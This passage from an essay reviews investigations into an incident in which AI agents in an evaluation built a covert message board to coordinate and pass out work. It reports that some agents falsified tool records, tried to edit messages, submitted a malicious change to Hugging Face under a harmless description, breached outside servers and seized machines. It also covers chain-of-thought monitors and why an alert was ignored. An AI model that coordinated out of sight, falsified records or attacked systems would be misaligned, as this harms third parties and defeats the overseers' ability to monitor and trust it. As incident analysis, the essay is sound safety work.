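OpenAI dates the first message on the message board to 16:01 on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues date it to about 23:00. OpenAI probably counted the agent's first test, because Wijk and colleagues say that the agent created some test directories and had the idea of using them for messages seven hours later. A server log would contain the same kind of entry for a test directory as for a message, so only the agent's written reasoning shows the difference.

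### Following one habit from agent to agent

As in the invoicing case, Wijk and colleagues had to ask whether one agent had copied another or thought of the same idea independently. They traced this for mailboxes, a convention the agents developed as the board became crowded. An agent would create a directory under its own name, and others would leave messages in it.

The first mailbox that Wijk and colleagues know of appeared at 21:13 on 9 July, and no agent ever used it. About five hours later, another agent created one. It wrote in its reasoning that this was not the existing convention and that it might introduce a new one, so they believe it invented the mailbox independently. From the order of events alone, they might well have concluded that the second agent had copied the first.

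About eight hours after that, a third agent created a mailbox. Within roughly seven minutes, a fourth agent had looked inside it, written in its reasoning that it would use this new convention, and created its own mailbox, which eventually held 124 entries. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. The fourth agent's reasoning shows the step between reading something and acting on it, which is missing from the coders' records.

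The written reasoning, the inspection of the other mailbox and the timing all support the same explanation for the fourth agent's choice. They don't prove it, because written reasoning can be misleading, as the work on Watson showed. But I think this is the best evidence in either report that an investigator can sometimes trace an emergent habit afterwards, if somebody kept both the shared medium and the transcripts.

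The investigators could also trace larger patterns, though with more difficulty. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that came from this agent, directly or through others. Counting messages could have identified it as a hub, but finding the indirect assignments required reading what the agents passed on.

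### Gaps and falsified records

Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some broke off early. In others, the agent's container (the closed-off part of the machine it worked in) had crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the recent part of the agent's transcript and memory. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these resets removed 3% to 4% of the activity after agents joined the board. One agent later found messages of its own on the board that it didn't remember sending and that were missing from its transcript.

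The board's record wasn't complete either, because agents also exchanged information in other parts of the store, on an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the communication through Artifactory. Wijk and colleagues consider this plausible but didn't check it carefully. Their searches suggest that channels outside Artifactory carried only a small share of the communication.

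Some agents also tried to delete or edit messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempt, but OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the machines it ran on. The investigators had no transcripts from that day, so they can't rule out later changes.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified tool records. The falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may be referring to different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy. For actions against Hugging Face, an investigator could compare a doubtful transcript with Hugging Face's server logs, but there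 may be no second record of what an agent did inside its own sandbox.

### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, they would total about two billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site, so they had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

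The analysis agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, including attacks on Hugging Face, deception and attempts to alter records. They rated what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of reports. The investigators checked samples by hand, but the messages were hard to understand without context. For some of the 12 searches, the investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis.

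They caught several serious errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed the falsified tool records. These problems fit the results on Who&When, where models were poor at finding the decisive step even in much shorter logs.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

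Another reason for caution is that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model that did the analysis. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice the model lying, but say they might have missed any lies. Using a different company's model for part of the analysis would have helped, since its errors would probably have overlapped less with the first model's.

These weaknesses matter more for some claims than for others. Tracing 100 messages to their authors produces specific results that a person can check. Judgements about what motivated an agent are much less certain, and the two August reports differ on this. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

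An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail. Most agents seem to have had both motives, so I put little weight on the exact split.

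The transcripts give stronger evidence of why the scorer mattered so much. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never used such a check, so the agents could have just submitted them. Hugging Face could not have discovered this mistaken belief from its server logs.

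### How independent the investigation was

The most obvious objection to Wijk and colleagues' account is that OpenAI controlled the evidence. It supplied the data and the analysis model, chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had collected over 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 and made them paraphrase others.

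They also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and they acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them beyond what the report notes.

Some evidence suggests that the arrangement worked fairly well. The investigators showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was incomplete, and OpenAI confirmed this with a larger test and then provided a better set. The published report also criticises its own methods at length. OpenAI also allowed a third visit, which a company that wanted to hide the scale of the attack could have refused.

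The restricted scope is a bigger limitation. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and only one is from before OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July. The investigators couldn't study how the habit of using message boards arose during training in May, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Their report therefore reconstructs about a week well, but readers still depend on OpenAI for most of the longer story.

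### Whether a monitor would have caught it

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it had deployed by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face in July. In this kind of monitoring, a program, usually another model, checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

The timing is plausible. By Wijk and colleagues' dates, the first message appeared about 54 hours before Hugging Face's server first leaked data, so the monitor would have had to raise the alarm within about 29 hours. Some agents wrote openly and excitedly in their reasoning that they had found a covert way to reach other agents, and the agents seldom wrote about hiding from humans.

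Six hours after the first message, 76 agents had posted on the board. If the monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, it would have flagged at least one about 98% of the time. The monitor's mistakes wouldn't be independent, but it would have had many chances to notice the same behaviour.

OpenAI gives no data to support the claim, however. It doesn't say how many transcripts it tested or how often the monitor flags harmless runs. With tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate of false alarms could make a real one hard to find. The monitor may also have benefited from hindsight. OpenAI says its reviews after the incident improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour, so testing the improved system on the same incident would overstate how well it works. Wijk and colleagues didn't assess the claim, because OpenAI's report was outside their scope.

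I find it believable that the monitor would have produced an alert. It is less clear that the alert would have prevented the attack, because responders had already followed an alert on 27 June to a message board and let the run continue.

OpenAI's commitments in August address this second problem as well as the first. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on the agents that write code inside the company. It said it had extended this monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and aimed to cover every use in which a model has tools. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts are meant to reach someone at any hour. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

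The most important change may be that the responsible teams, once summoned by an alert, have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false and are otherwise expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents a reason to escalate an incident. Under these rules, the responders on 27 June would have been expected to pause the run, because they had already found the message board and could hardly have called the alert false.
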